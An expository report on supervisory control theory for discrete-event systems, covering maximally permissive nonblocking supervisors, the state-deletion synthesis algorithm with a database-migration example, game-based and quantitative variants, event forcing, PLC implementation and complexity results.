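A maximally permissive supervisor forbids only what it must and leaves the rest to the plant. If it forbids an event after a history that its closed loop can produce, every other suitable supervisor that allows that history must forbid the event too. Each refusal therefore follows from the model and the specification, not from an engineer's design choices. This matters for AI agents because unnecessary refusals have drawbacks, which a later section discusses.

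The remaining choices can then depend on things the model leaves out. In the factory where two machines feed a buffer, suppose both machines are idle and the buffer has one free slot. The maximally permissive supervisor allows either machine to start, and once one has started, it forbids the other from starting. A scheduling program can choose the machine that is cheaper to run that day. The factory can also replace the scheduler without risking an overflow.

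The nonblocking property is less robust. A scheduler that never allows certain events is in effect a second supervisor, and the two together can block, as in the example of the two doors.

According to Ramadge and Wonham, uniqueness can also make it considerably easier to find even one workable supervisor, because there is a single natural candidate and no need to compare many solutions when none is clearly the best. They add that an idealized model with an optimal solution can guide work on more realistic problems that lack one.

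A maximally permissive supervisor has the disadvantage of allowing everything the specification fails to rule out. If the designer of the disk clean-up program marks both Home and Done but forgets a rule against emptying the trash too early, the supervisor allows *purge*. A cautious engineer writing the supervisor by hand might have forbidden it anyway.

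## How is the supervisor computed?

E↑ is the union of all controllable languages within the specification E. There may be infinitely many of these, so a computer cannot go through them one by one. In the 1987 companion paper, *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, Wonham and Ramadge instead start from E and remove, step by step, strings that cannot belong to E↑. If finite automata describe the plant and the specification, this ends after finitely many steps. In practice, a program deletes states from an automaton until the remaining reachable states form the closed loop.

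### Combining the plant and the specification

The program first builds one automaton that tracks both the plant and the specification. Each state is a pair (p, s), where p is a state of the plant and s is a state of an automaton for the specification. An event changes both parts at once. A pair is marked if both p and s are marked.

The specification automaton may have no transition for an event that the plant can produce. *A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt, 2020) adds a state, called Violated here, to handle such events. Every event that the specification rules out leads to Violated, and no transition leads out of it. The forbidden states of the combined automaton are the pairs that contain Violated.

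The machine has the states Idle, Working and Down, and the specification again allows at most one breakdown. The specification automaton has the states None, Once and Violated, and each breakdown moves it to the next state. After a breakdown and a repair, the combined state is (Idle, Once). Another start could lead to the forbidden state (Down, Violated), so the supervisor forbids *start* in (Idle, Once) but allows it in (Idle, None). The supervisor can decide this from the current pair of states without storing the whole history.

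The program also needs the reason an event is missing from a combined state. *Overview and Performance Evaluation of Supervisory Controller Synthesis with Eclipse ESCET v4.0* (Hendriks, Reniers and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in ESCET, an open-source toolkit. Engineers label each automaton as part of the plant or as a requirement. If the plant rules out an event, it is physically impossible and the supervisor can ignore it. If only a requirement rules it out, the event can happen and the supervisor has to prevent it. If an engineer mistakenly labels "no second breakdown" as part of the plant, a second breakdown is impossible in the model, so the supervisor lets the machine start again.

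### The algorithm

1. Combine the plant and the specification into one automaton.
2. Delete all forbidden states.
3. Delete all states that are not coreachable, counting only paths through states that remain.
4. Delete all states from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state. Continue until there are no more such states.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until neither deletes anything.
6. If the initial state has been deleted, no suitable supervisor exists. Otherwise, forbid every controllable event that leads from a remaining state to a deleted one, and allow everything else.

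In step 3, the program searches backward from the remaining marked states. It adds every state with an event leading into one of them, then every state with an event leading into one of those, and so on. It then deletes every state the search has not found. In step 4, it searches backward from the deleted states, following only uncontrollable events.

*Module 3.3* of the Eclipse ESCET toolkit's online course teaches nearly the same procedure. It adds an optional step that deletes states the system can no longer reach from its initial state, which makes the result smaller but does not change what the closed loop can do.

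### A database migration

Suppose a team wants to migrate a database to a new format and can make a backup first. The model has seven states. Home, where the database is in working order, is the initial state and the only marked one.

| State | Controllable events | Uncontrollable events |
|---|---|---|
| Home | *backup* to Backed-up; *start* to Migrating-bare | none |
| Backed-up | *start* to Migrating-safe; *wait* to Backup-expired | none |
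| Backup-expired | *start* to Migrating-bare | none |
| Migrating-safe | *discard* to Migrating-bare | *ok* to Home; *fail* to Failed-with-backup |
| Migrating-bare | none | *ok* to Home; *fail* to Failed-without-backup |
| Failed-with-backup | *restore* to Home | none |
| Failed-without-backup | none | none |

The only requirement is that the system can always return to Home. There are no forbidden states, so the first two steps change nothing.

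In the first round, the backward search from Home finds both migrating states, since *ok* leads from each to Home, and it finds Failed-with-backup through *restore*. It then finds Backed-up and Backup-expired, where the team can start a migration. It does not find Failed-without-backup, which has no exit, so step 3 deletes that state. Step 4 then deletes Migrating-bare, because *fail* leads from there to the deleted state and the supervisor cannot forbid a failure. The events that lead into Migrating-bare are all controllable, so step 4 stops there.

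In the second round, step 3 deletes Backup-expired because it no longer has a path to Home. Its only event, *start*, leads to Migrating-bare, which has already been deleted. Step 4 deletes nothing, because the only event leading to Backup-expired is *wait*, which the supervisor can forbid.

In the **third round**, Home, Backed-up, Migrating-safe and Failed-with-backup remain. All four have a path to Home, and no uncontrollable event leads out of the group, so the algorithm moves on to step 6.

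The supervisor forbids the three controllable events that lead from a remaining state to a deleted one: *start* in Home, *wait* in Backed-up, and *discard* in Migrating-safe. The team can still make a backup and then start the migration. If the migration succeeds, the system returns to Home, and if it fails, the team can restore the backup.

The team must have a backup before it starts the migration and must keep it until the migration is over. This rule follows from the list of events and the choice of Home as the marked state, although the requirement contains nothing about backups. Because the model omits probabilities, the rule would be the same if only one migration in a million failed.

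According to Hendriks and colleagues, ESCET's output expresses the supervisor's extra restrictions as a condition added to each controllable event. For the migration, *start* would be possible only in Backed-up, *wait* and *discard* would never be possible, and *backup* and *restore* would have no extra restrictions.

### Why the two deletions must alternate

Suppose the program stopped after the first round, when it had run each deletion once. Backup-expired would remain, so the supervisor would allow *wait*. It would also forbid *start* in Backup-expired, because *start* leads to a deleted state. If the team then let the backup expire, no further event would be allowed. The supervisor would have created this deadlock, since the plant has none in Backup-expired.

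Deleting states because of uncontrollable events can thus cut other states off from the marked ones. The reverse also happens. Suppose we change the example so that the backup expires by itself after some time, which makes *expire*, the event from Backed-up to Backup-expired, uncontrollable.

The first round is the same as before, and the second still deletes Backup-expired. But now an uncontrollable event leads from Backed-up to Backup-expired, so step 4 also deletes Backed-up. A third round deletes nothing, so Home, Migrating-safe and Failed-with-backup remain.

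The supervisor has to forbid both events that are possible in Home, because *backup* leads to Backed-up and *start* leads to Migrating-bare. The system therefore never leaves Home and does no work. The supervisor is still nonblocking, because Home is marked. It is also maximally permissive, because allowing either event would risk reaching a state with no way back.

The computation keeps Migrating-safe and Failed-with-backup even though the closed loop cannot reach them. Schmuck and colleagues point out that such states can be useful, because a supervisor can take over if the system is in one of them. If someone has already started a migration with a valid backup, for example, the supervisor can keep the system recoverable from then on by forbidding *discard*.

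An engineer could easily overlook that the supervisor does nothing useful, because the tool would not report an error. According to Eclipse ESCET's *Resulting supervisor*, the tool reports an error if no initial state remains and otherwise writes an output file. Here the initial state, Home, remains. Eclipse ESCET's *Data-based supervisory controller synthesis* also notes that the tool does not prevent deadlock in marked states.

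A different marking would reveal the problem. Suppose the designer adds a state Done, lets *ok* lead there instead of to Home, and marks only Done. With *expire* uncontrollable, the algorithm again deletes Failed-without-backup, Migrating-bare, Backup-expired and Backed-up. Home then has no path to Done, so the algorithm deletes Home, the initial state, and no supervisor exists. If the supervisor can forbid *wait*, as in the first version, the same marking gives a supervisor with the same three restrictions as before.

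The designer may also have left something out of the model. An expired backup does no damage, and a real team could make a new one. If we add a controllable event *renew* from Backup-expired to Backed-up, Backup-expired has a path to Home. The algorithm then deletes only Failed-without-backup and Migrating-bare, and the team can work even though backups expire.

### Why the result is the largest possible

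The algorithm deletes a state only if no suitable supervisor could ever let the system enter it. To prove this, we write one round as a function on sets of states. For a set X of states in the combined automaton:

- C(X) contains the states in X from which a path inside X leads to a marked state.
- U(X) is the largest part of X that no uncontrollable event can leave.

The algorithm starts with the set X₀ of all states that are not forbidden, and computes

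X₁ = U(C(X₀)), X₂ = U(C(X₁)), and so on,

until the set stops changing. In the first version of the migration, the sets have 7, 5, 4 and 4 states. The last one is a *fixed point*, a set that another round leaves as it is.

For any suitable supervisor, let Y be the set of states its closed loop can reach. No uncontrollable event leads out of Y, since the supervisor cannot disable such events. Because the supervisor is nonblocking, every state in Y has a path inside Y to a marked state. So Y is a fixed point too, and it lies within X₀ because the supervisor avoids forbidden states.

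Adding states to a set never removes states from the result of a round, because extra states can only add paths and let more uncontrollable events stay within the set. A round leaves Y unchanged and turns X₀ into X₁, so Y lies within X₁ because it lies within X₀. By the same argument, Y lies within X₂ and every later set, so the final set contains every state that any suitable supervisor lets the system reach.

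The supervisor from step 6 is suitable because it keeps the system within this final set and allows a path from each state there to a marked state. It forbids only events that lead out of the set, which every other suitable supervisor must also prevent. The order of the deletions doesn't affect the result, so a program can run step 4 before step 3 or delete states one at a time.

Ramadge and Wonham state the same computation for languages. Each round takes a language K and keeps the strings in the specification E that have no prefix from which an uncontrollable event can lead out of pfx(K). They do not need a separate step for coreachability, because every string in pfx(K) can be extended to a string in K. E↑ is the largest language that a round leaves unchanged.

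Schmuck and colleagues show that the computation contains one fixed point inside another. The inner loop searches for coreachable states, starting from the marked states and adding more until it finds nothing new. The outer loop starts with a large set of states and removes some on each pass. After each removal, the classical algorithm restarts the inner search, and these repeated searches take up much of the running time.

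### How long it takes

Let n be the number of states in the combined automaton and e the number of events. Each state has at most one transition for each event, so there are at most ne transitions. A backward search checks each transition once, so its time grows at most in proportion to ne, written O(ne). Every round except the last deletes at least one state, so there are at most n + 1 rounds, and the total time is O(n²e).

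The migration with the uncontrollable *expire* shows how a slow case can arise. The first round deletes two states, which reveals that two more must be deleted. A longer chain of n states built the same way would lose two states per round and need about n/2 rounds.

Here n is the number of states in the combined automaton, which can be as large as the number of plant states times the number of specification states. If the plant consists of many components, n can become enormous, as discussed in a later section.

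Ziller and Schneider's method in *Reducing Complexity of Supervisor Synthesis* avoids most of the repeated searches. After one full search at the start, it uses a simpler test, deleting any unmarked state whose events all lead to deleted states. A program can apply this test and the one for uncontrollable events in a single pass that takes O(ne) time. In the migration, the simpler test deletes Backup-expired at once because its only event leads to Migrating-bare.

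The simpler test can miss a livelock. Suppose the team can also *check* the expired backup, an event that leads from Backup-expired back to the same state. The state passes the test because it now has an event that does not lead to a deleted state, but the team can do nothing there except keep checking forever. Ziller and Schneider call a group of states like this a hidden livelock component. In 1994, Ziller and José Cury tried to handle everything in one pass, but their method could not guarantee a result without livelocks.

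Ziller and Schneider therefore run a full search for hidden livelocks after the pass. If there are none, the method finishes in O(ne) time. If there are some, it deletes them and continues, and in the worst case it still takes O(n²e) time. Hidden livelocks cannot occur in a system without cycles or in one where every state is marked.

The new method was tested on nim, a game in which two players take turns removing matches from rows and the one who takes the last match loses. One player's moves are controllable and the other's are not. The specification excludes the state in which the player with controllable moves has lost, so a supervisor is a winning strategy for that player. With 11 rows, the classical method took about 21.5 days and the new one took about 32 minutes. With 12 rows, the classical method ran out of memory, while the new one finished in about 50 hours. Nim suits the new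 method particularly well because removed matches never come back, so the game has no cycles.

### The same problem as a game

*Games for Efficient Supervisor Synthesis* (Hausmann, Jha and Piterman, 2023) improved the worst-case running time from O(n²e) to O(max(n², ne)). It turns the whole problem, including the nonblocking requirement, into a game for which computer scientists already had a fast algorithm.

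The two players are the controller and the environment, and they move a token around a graph. Each state x of the plant, which here already includes the specification, becomes two vertices. The environment moves when the token is at u(x), and the controller moves when it is at c(x):

- From u(x), the environment can choose an uncontrollable event that is possible in x. If the event leads to the state y, the token goes to u(y). The environment can also pass, which takes the token to c(x).
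- From c(x), the controller can choose any event that is possible in x, *including an uncontrollable one*. If it leads to y, the token goes to u(y). The controller can also pass, which takes the token back to u(x).

An edge is marked if the environment chooses an event on it, or if it is one of the two edges between u(x) and c(x) for a marked state x of the plant. The controller wins if the token travels along marked edges infinitely often, which is called a Büchi condition.

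If the environment keeps choosing events forever, the controller wins, because each of those choices uses a marked edge. The environment can therefore win only if, from some point on, it passes on every turn. The controller then chooses all the events, and it wins if it can bring the system to a marked state and stay there, or keep returning to marked states. It can follow any path to a marked state, because it may choose uncontrollable events as well as controllable ones.

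But the environment can decide when to stop, so it will first try to use uncontrollable events to reach a state with no path to a marked state. The controller can therefore win from u(x) only if it can keep the system in states that have a path to a marked state, whatever uncontrollable events occur. The deletion algorithm keeps exactly the states from which the controller can do this.

In the migration, the environment wins from u(Migrating-bare). It chooses *fail*, which takes the token to u(Failed-without-backup), and then always passes. No event is possible there, so the token moves back and forth between two vertices along unmarked edges. The environment also wins from u(Backup-expired). After it passes, the controller can either pass too, which gains nothing, or choose *start*, which takes the token to u(Migrating-bare). The controller wins from the u-vertices of the other four states.

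The supervisor allows every controllable event that leads from one of these winning states to another, so it may allow much more than the controller's winning strategy does. At Home, for example, the controller can win by passing for ever, because Home is marked. The supervisor still allows *backup*, because the controller can also win from u(Backed-up). Allowing all such events gives a unique least restrictive supervisor, even though Büchi games generally have no least restrictive winning strategy, for the reason shown in the earlier example where *g* had to happen infinitely often.

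In 2012, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Monika Henzinger published an algorithm that finds the winning vertices of a Büchi game in time proportional to the square of the number of vertices. The game here has 2n vertices, so solving it takes O(n²). Reading the plant and building the game takes O(ne), which makes the total O(n² + ne). With 1,000 states and 50 events, the classical bound n²e is 50 million and the new one is about 1 million. These worst-case bounds ignore constant factors, so they do not show which program would be faster on a given plant. For a plant without hidden livelocks and with fewer events than states, Ziller and Schneider's O(ne) bound is even lower.

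Earlier translations into games were larger because they modelled the supervisor's choice of which events to allow. According to Hausmann and colleagues, one needed a vertex for every possible set of allowed events, so its size grew exponentially with the number of events. Another had about ne vertices and led to a running time of O(n²e³). The new translation instead models the environment's choice of when to let the controller act.

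The result also showed that a game with a *linear* winning condition can solve the problem, contrary to what Hausmann and colleagues describe as a widely held belief. Whether a run satisfies a linear condition depends only on that run, not on what else could have happened. The belief was plausible because linear temporal logic cannot express the nonblocking requirement, AG EF marked.

The Büchi condition is linear, since a single infinite play determines who has won. This is consistent with the earlier result about temporal logic, which concerns runs of the plant itself. The game adds moves that express the part of the requirement that a single run of the plant cannot. Instead of requiring that a path to a marked state exists, the game requires that the controller can follow such a path whenever the environment stops interfering, and the play shows whether the controller did so.

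## Does a nonblocking supervisor ensure that the system really returns?

A nonblocking supervisor ensures that the plant can always reach a marked state (AG EF marked), but not that it will. In the database migration, the supervisor allows *restore* after every failure, so the team can always bring the database back. If the team never does, the database stays broken, even though the supervisor is nonblocking.

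### An exit that nobody takes

Suppose a robot collects parcels from a storeroom and starts at Home, the only marked state:

- From Home, *leave* leads to Corridor.
- From Corridor, *fetch* leads to Storeroom, and *return* leads to Home.
- From Storeroom, *carry* leads back to Corridor.

Every state has a path to Home, so a supervisor that forbids nothing is nonblocking. But the robot can leave home and then go back and forth between the corridor and the storeroom forever. Each time it is in the corridor, the supervisor allows *return*, but *fetch* happens instead. The robot could also stop in the corridor and do nothing more.

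The loop is not a livelock in the sense used so far, because the robot can always leave it. The supervisor could end the loop only by forbidding *fetch* at some point. A maximally permissive supervisor never does this, since the robot can still get home after any number of trips.

According to Schmuck and colleagues, ordinary supervisor synthesis can enforce safety while preserving whatever liveness the plant already has. A nonblocking supervisor preserves any tendency the robot already has to return home, but does not add one.

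### When return is certain

A path to a marked state is enough if the plant's events occur at random under certain conditions. Suppose that the closed loop has finitely many states and that some event always occurs in an unmarked state. Suppose also that the probability of each event depends only on the current state, and is positive whenever the event is possible and allowed. Under a nonblocking supervisor, the system then reaches a marked state with probability one, whatever state it is in.

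To prove this, let n be the number of closed-loop states and p the smallest probability of any event. A shortest path to a marked state visits no state twice, so it has at most n − 1 events. The system follows that path with probability at least ε = pⁿ⁻¹. In any block of n − 1 events, the probability that it reaches no marked state is therefore at most 1 − ε. The probability that it reaches none in k successive blocks is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

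Conversely, if the supervisor is blocking, the system has some chance of entering a state with no path to a marked state, and from there it never returns. Under these assumptions, a supervisor is therefore nonblocking exactly when the system is certain to return.

Without the assumptions, return may be uncertain:

- **Infinitely many states.** Suppose a buffer without a size limit holds one part, and each event adds a part with probability 2/3 or removes one with probability 1/3. The buffer can always become empty again, but the probability that it ever does is only 1/2.
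- **Choices that depend on the past.** Suppose the robot goes home with probability 1/4 on its first visit to the corridor, 1/9 on its second, 1/16 on its third, and so on. The probability that it never goes home is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals 1/2.
- **Events with probability zero.** A robot with a fixed rule to choose *fetch* never goes home.

The proof requires only that every allowed event keeps at least some fixed probability p, so choices may depend on the past. A language model chooses its next action based on everything in its context, so a designer cannot simply assume such a minimum. The model may also keep proposing an action that the supervisor refuses.

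A similar result holds without probabilities. Call a run *fair* if, whenever it visits a state infinitely often, it takes each allowed event there infinitely often. A fair infinite run of a finite system must visit some state infinitely often. It therefore also takes every event on a path from that state to a marked state infinitely often, so it keeps reaching the marked state.

Even when return is certain, it can be slow. If the robot goes home with probability 0.001 on each visit to the corridor, it needs 1,000 visits on average. It has a 37% chance of still being out after 1,000 visits and 0.7% after 5,000.

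Longer routes can take far longer to complete. Suppose the way back takes 20 steps, and each step has an even chance of sending the system back to the start of the route. The system then needs about 2.1 million steps on average to return, just as it takes about 2.1 million coin tosses on average to get 20 heads in a row. A supervisor could shorten the wait by forbidding some of the events that send the system back to the start, but the nonblocking requirement doesn't require it to.

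### A limit on the number of steps

A designer can require that a marked state stay reachable and also limit how many events the system takes to reach one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, call a supervisor *quantitatively nonblocking* with respect to a number N if it is nonblocking and every path in the closed loop from an unmarked state to its first marked state has at most N events.

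The definition applies to every path, not just the shortest one, so it rules out loops among unmarked states. A system with such a loop could repeat it any number of times before exiting, so its paths could be arbitrarily long. For the parcel robot, a limit of N = 3, counted from its arrival in the corridor, allows one trip to the storeroom (fetch·carry·return), and a limit of 5 allows two trips.

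For a fixed N, there is again a single least restrictive supervisor, because the union of two languages K₁ and K₂ that meet the limit also meets it. Take any path to a first marked string in the union. That string belongs to one of the two languages, say K₁. No earlier string on the path belongs to K₁, since it would then be in the union too. The path therefore also leads to a first marked string in K₁, so it has at most N events. The limit N serves the same purpose as the deadline for *g* in an earlier example, where a requirement without a deadline had no best solution.

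The computation of Zhang and colleagues has two stages:

1. Add a counter to each state for the number of events since the system entered the current stretch of unmarked states. Remove every transition that would bring the counter to N without reaching a marked state.
2. Apply the standard algorithm to the result, to deal with removed transitions that the supervisor cannot in fact forbid.

The stages do not have to alternate, because the second never breaks the limit. The first stage takes time proportional to N times the number of transitions, and it can produce N copies of each state.

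Writing the limit as an ordinary specification and combining it with the others can fail. Another specification may rule out some of the marked strings needed to meet the limit, and the distance to the next marked string may then exceed N.

The method's main example is a delivery vehicle that moves between six zones, two of which are service areas and count as marked. The route from zone 0 through zone 5 to zone 4 is closed for road works, so the vehicle must not use it. An ordinary nonblocking supervisor enforces this but lets the vehicle shuttle between zones 3 and 4 indefinitely. If the vehicle must reach a service area within three moves, the new supervisor also forbids the move from zone 3 to zone 4, because an uncontrollable move from zone 4 can put the vehicle on a route back that is too long, even though other routes are short enough.

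A limit restricts what the system may do, and sometimes no supervisor can meet one. Suppose a program sends a message over a channel that may lose it. The uncontrollable event *lost* leads back to the unmarked initial state, from which the program can send again, and the uncontrollable event *delivered* leads to the only marked state. An ordinary nonblocking supervisor exists because delivery is always possible, but no supervisor can meet any limit N, however large, because the channel may lose every message. Zhang and colleagues mention communication protocols as a use for their method, but it can help there only if the number of successive losses is also limited.

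The limit also counts events, not minutes. A vehicle that must reach a service area within three moves can still park after the second.

### Systems that run for ever

Some tasks have no natural deadline but must come round again and again. Jiao, Zhang and Cai (2021), in *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior*, require three things of such a system:

- Every finite string has a continuation to a marked state, as in the ordinary definition.
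- Every finite string has an infinite continuation, so the system never runs out of possible events.
- Every infinite run visits marked states infinitely often.

They call the last condition freedom from livelock. They use "livelock" more broadly than this report does, to include loops that the system could leave but never does.

Their example is a robot that patrols five zones. It can recharge in zones 0 and 3, which are marked. It must stay out of zone 4 and inspect zone 1 again and again. An earlier method by John Thistle and Wonham produces a supervisor for the inspection requirement, but this supervisor allows a run in which the robot keeps inspecting zone 1 and never recharges.

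Simple repairs do not work. If the designer adds the charging zones to the list of zones to revisit, the robot can satisfy the requirement by visiting any one zone on the list infinitely often, so it may recharge forever and never inspect anything. If the designer lists only the zones that are both charging and inspection zones, the list is empty and the robot cannot satisfy the requirement at all.

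Jiao and colleagues instead alternate between an algorithm for finite strings and one for infinite runs until the results agree. They then break each remaining bad loop by forbidding a controllable event on it. In the example, they forbid two events at particular points of the patrol.

The drawback is that there may be no least restrictive supervisor, for the reason given earlier about unions of infinitely many languages. For the parcel robot, any limit on the number of trips per outing would work, but a higher limit is always less restrictive.

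In a finite closed loop, requiring the system to keep returning always limits the number of steps it can take before it returns. A path through unmarked states cannot visit the same closed-loop state twice, because the system could then repeat that part for ever. If the designer chooses the limit N in advance, there is a unique best supervisor for that N. Otherwise, the algorithm selects one of many possible supervisors.

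### Several goals that must all stay open

An ordinary nonblocking supervisor only has to keep at least one marked state reachable, which may not be enough if the marked states stand for different tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe two variants. *Multitasking* supervisory control requires that the system can complete every task, but doesn't limit how many steps this takes. *Generalised nonblocking* requires paths from reachable states to a subset of marked states that represents a particular property.

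The earlier argument about combining supervisors still works when several sets of states must each stay reachable, so a least restrictive supervisor exists whenever any suitable one does. But the goals may exclude each other, as Home and Done do in the disk clean-up program.

Zhang and colleagues also give each goal its own limit. Suppose the delivery vehicle must be able to serve zone 1 within three moves and zone 2 within four, wherever it is and whatever route it follows. The supervisor for the simpler limit fails here because it lets the vehicle move back and forth between zones 2 and 3 without ever visiting zone 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that a least restrictive supervisor exists for separate limits too, if any supervisor can meet them.

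The only open route may also include events that the designer would rather not rely on. Suppose a depot's order ends when either the depot dispatches a parcel or the customer cancels. If a safety rule forbids the dispatch, the system is still nonblocking because the customer can cancel. In *Supervisory Control with Progressive Events*, Ware and Malik let the designer exclude such solutions by listing the *progressive* events. Only paths made up entirely of these events count towards completing a task. If *dispatch* is progressive and *cancel* is not, the depot's supervisor is no longer acceptable.

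### Supervisors that can force events

All of these methods work by forbidding events. In *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, Reniers and Cai (2024) also let the supervisor force some events, called *forcible* events, by making one happen before anything else does. The forced event *pre-empts* all others, including uncontrollable ones.

Forcible events need not be controllable. A pedestrian can force a street crossing by speeding up or forbid it by waiting, so the crossing is both forcible and controllable. Air traffic control can make an aircraft land within the next 15 minutes but cannot keep it in the air forever, so the landing is forcible but uncontrollable.

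After each history, the supervisor now has two options. It can allow some events as before, including all the uncontrollable ones, or it can name one or more forcible events, one of which then happens next. This changes which languages a supervisor can achieve. A language K is *forcibly controllable* if at least one of the following holds after every prefix s of a string in K:

- Every uncontrollable event that the plant can produce after s leads to another prefix of a string in K.
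- K continues after s with at least one forcible event, and with no event that is not forcible.

Reniers and Cai prove that a nonblocking supervisor with this power can achieve a nonempty language of marked strings exactly when the language is forcibly controllable. Unions of forcibly controllable languages are also forcibly controllable, so there is again a largest solution, but only if the supervisor may leave open which of several suitable events to force. If it has to choose one, there is generally no best choice.

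The algorithm changes mainly in the step that deletes states because of uncontrollable events. If such an event leads from a state to a deleted one, the algorithm now keeps the state as long as a forcible event leads from it to a remaining state. The program has to record the states it keeps this way, because it must delete them after all if it later deletes the states their forcible events lead to. The worst-case time is still O(n²e).

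In the database migration example, the backup could expire by itself, so the ordinary supervisor had to forbid everything in Home and no migration ever took place. A supervisor that can force *start* can allow a backup and then start the migration at once, before the backup can expire. The algorithm then keeps the state Backed-up, and the team can run the migration. This assumes that the forced event always comes first. If the backup may expire in the moment before the migration starts, the model is wrong and the system can get stuck.

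In the first of two case studies, Reniers and Cai consider two machines in a row with room for one part between them. The ordinary supervisor does not let the first machine start while a part is waiting, because that machine could finish at any time and would have nowhere to put its part. A supervisor that can force the second machine to start can let the first start while a part is waiting, as long as the second is idle, because it can make the second take the waiting part before the first finishes. If it can also force the second machine to finish, it can let the first start even when the second is busy.

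The other case study adds breakdowns and a rule that the second machine has priority for repair. Here too, the supervisor lets the first machine start when the ordinary supervisor would forbid it, and avoids trouble by forcing the second machine's start or repair. Being able to force the first machine's events makes no difference.

In both cases, forcing makes the supervisor more permissive but does not make the system return. Reniers and Cai keep the ordinary definition of nonblocking, and their supervisor forces an event only to pre-empt an uncontrollable one that would lead out of the permitted language. No uncontrollable event can occur after a failed migration with a backup, so their supervisor would allow *restore* without forcing it. A designer who wants the database restored has to add a requirement like those described above, such as a limit on the number of steps, and also needs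 some assurance that events keep occurring.

### From a supervisor to a program

In the theory, the plant produces events and the supervisor forbids some of them. But many real machines wait for commands, an objection Reniers and Cai quote from a 1993 study of semiconductor equipment. A command such as *start* does not happen until a program sends it. The program must choose among the events the supervisor allows, and a bad choice can undo the nonblocking property.

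Morgenstern and Schneider's *Synthesizing Deterministic Controllers in Supervisory Control* gives an example with two tasks. From Idle, *start A* leads to Task A and *start B* leads to Task B, the marked state. Each task returns to Idle when it finishes. Starting either task while the other is running permanently breaks the system, so the supervisor forbids that and allows everything else.

A programmer might write a program that sends the first command on the list of allowed commands. In Idle, this is always *start A*. The system then alternates between Idle and Task A and never reaches Task B, because the program never sends *start B*. The program is therefore blocking, even though the supervisor is nonblocking. The program acts as a second supervisor, like the earlier scheduler that never allows certain events.

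*Implementation considerations in supervisory control* (Dietrich, Malik and colleagues, 2002) formalizes such a program as an *implementation*, a supervisor that allows at most one controllable event at a time. The paper gives conditions under which every implementation of a system is nonblocking, so the programmer can choose any of them. It applies these conditions to a chemical batch process. Morgenstern and Schneider object that the conditions are no help when a system doesn't meet them, even though a nonblocking implementation may exist. The example with two tasks doesn't meet them, but a program that always sends *start B* works.

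Their remedy is to change the backward search for coreachable states so that it finds a program of this kind whenever one exists:

1. Start with the marked states.
2. Add a state if one of its events leads to a state already in the set, and all its uncontrollable events do so too. Record the events that lead into the set.
3. Once a state has recorded events, do not add any others to it later, because they would take a longer way and might create a loop.

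For the two tasks, the search starts at Task B and records *start B* for Idle. It then adds Task A, which can only return to Idle. It never records *start A*, so the program always sends *start B*. Until the system reaches a marked state, every recorded event brings it closer to one, so the programmer may choose any of them. Morgenstern and Schneider call this property *forceable nonblocking*. Neither this property nor a limit on the number of steps can be guaranteed for the channel that may lose every message.

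In this example, the remedy also stops the system from ever doing task A. If the programmer wants both tasks done, the program can take turns or toss a coin each time the system is idle. With a fair coin, it sends *start B* after two tosses on average. Taking turns in each state also works for larger systems if the plant's uncontrollable events are fair in the sense defined above.

Other faults arise from the hardware. Factories often use programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read their sensors, run a program and set their outputs in a fixed cycle. Fabian and Hellgren, in *PLC-based Implementation of Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems*, argue that the gap between the abstract supervisor and its physical implementation was the main reason industry had made so little use of the theory. The abstract supervisor reacts to each event as it occurs, but these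 controllers read only signals, such as whether a button is down, and only once per cycle.

The program therefore has to turn signals into events, usually by detecting changes between one cycle and the next. It misses a signal that comes and goes within one cycle. If two signals change in the same cycle, it cannot determine which changed first, although the supervisor may have to respond differently to the two orders.

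The program may also react to one event more than once. Suppose one press of a button switches a machine from Off to On, and a second press switches it back. After the first press, one line of the program changes the recorded state to On. The press is still recorded when the next line runs, so that line changes the state back to Off. The recorded state may then no longer match the plant's, and the program may forbid the event that the plant needs in order to return. To avoid this, the program should use each event only once per cycle, for instance by deleting its record of the press after the first change.

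A program that carries out allowed commands until none is left, and only then reads its sensors again, can also fail to get back to the sensors. If *fetch* and *carry* are both commands, for example, it can keep sending them in turn forever. Eclipse's *Finite response check* describes a test for such loops of controllable events. The test repeatedly removes events that cannot be part of a loop. If no controllable events are left, the program always finishes its commands. If some are left, the test is inconclusive, because the system may not be able to follow the loop it has found.

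## How large a system can be handled?

The standard algorithm searches the combined automaton, so its running time depends on the number of states in that automaton. Ten components with ten states each can have up to 10¹⁰ combined states, and each additional ten-state component multiplies this maximum by ten. Engineers call this growth *state explosion*. At one byte per state, ten such components would need up to 10 gigabytes of memory, and twenty would need up to 100 billion gigabytes. The actual number of states can be lower because shared events make some combinations unreachable.

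Programs have computed nonblocking supervisors for plants with more than 10⁸⁰ states, but have failed on others with 10¹⁰ states or fewer. Whether they succeed depends largely on how closely a plant's components are connected.

### How hard the problem is in theory

Ten components with ten states each can be described by listing only 100 states, but those states form 10¹⁰ combinations. In 2000, Peyman Gohari and Wonham showed that no algorithm working from the short description is likely to be fast in general, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length. Their result applies when the plant consists of many components running side by side, and also when the specification consists of many smaller specifications that must all hold.

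Even checking whether a system is nonblocking is hard. In *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, Masopust (2017) studies the problem of deciding whether several automata that are each nonblocking form a nonblocking system together. In the combined system, a shared event can occur only when it is possible in every automaton that has it, and a state is marked only if all its parts are.

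| Automata | Difficulty of the check |
|---|---|
| One | easy, in time proportional to its size |
| A fixed number | easy in principle (NL-complete) |
| Any number, with no shared events | no check needed, since the system is always nonblocking |
| Any number, with exactly one shared event | NP-complete |
| Any number, with any shared events | PSPACE-complete |

Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem, and most experts believe none exists. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. Kurt Rohloff and Stéphane Lafortune proved the PSPACE result in 2005. The entry for a fixed number of automata can still mean a long search, because a search through ten automata with m states each may have to visit m¹⁰ combinations.

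Masopust's proof for the general case starts from another hard problem, deciding whether several automata accept a common string. It adds a shared event x that each automaton can take only after a string it accepts. After x, the first automaton can reach a marked state only through a second x, which the others do not allow. Each automaton is nonblocking alone, but together they block exactly when a common string exists.

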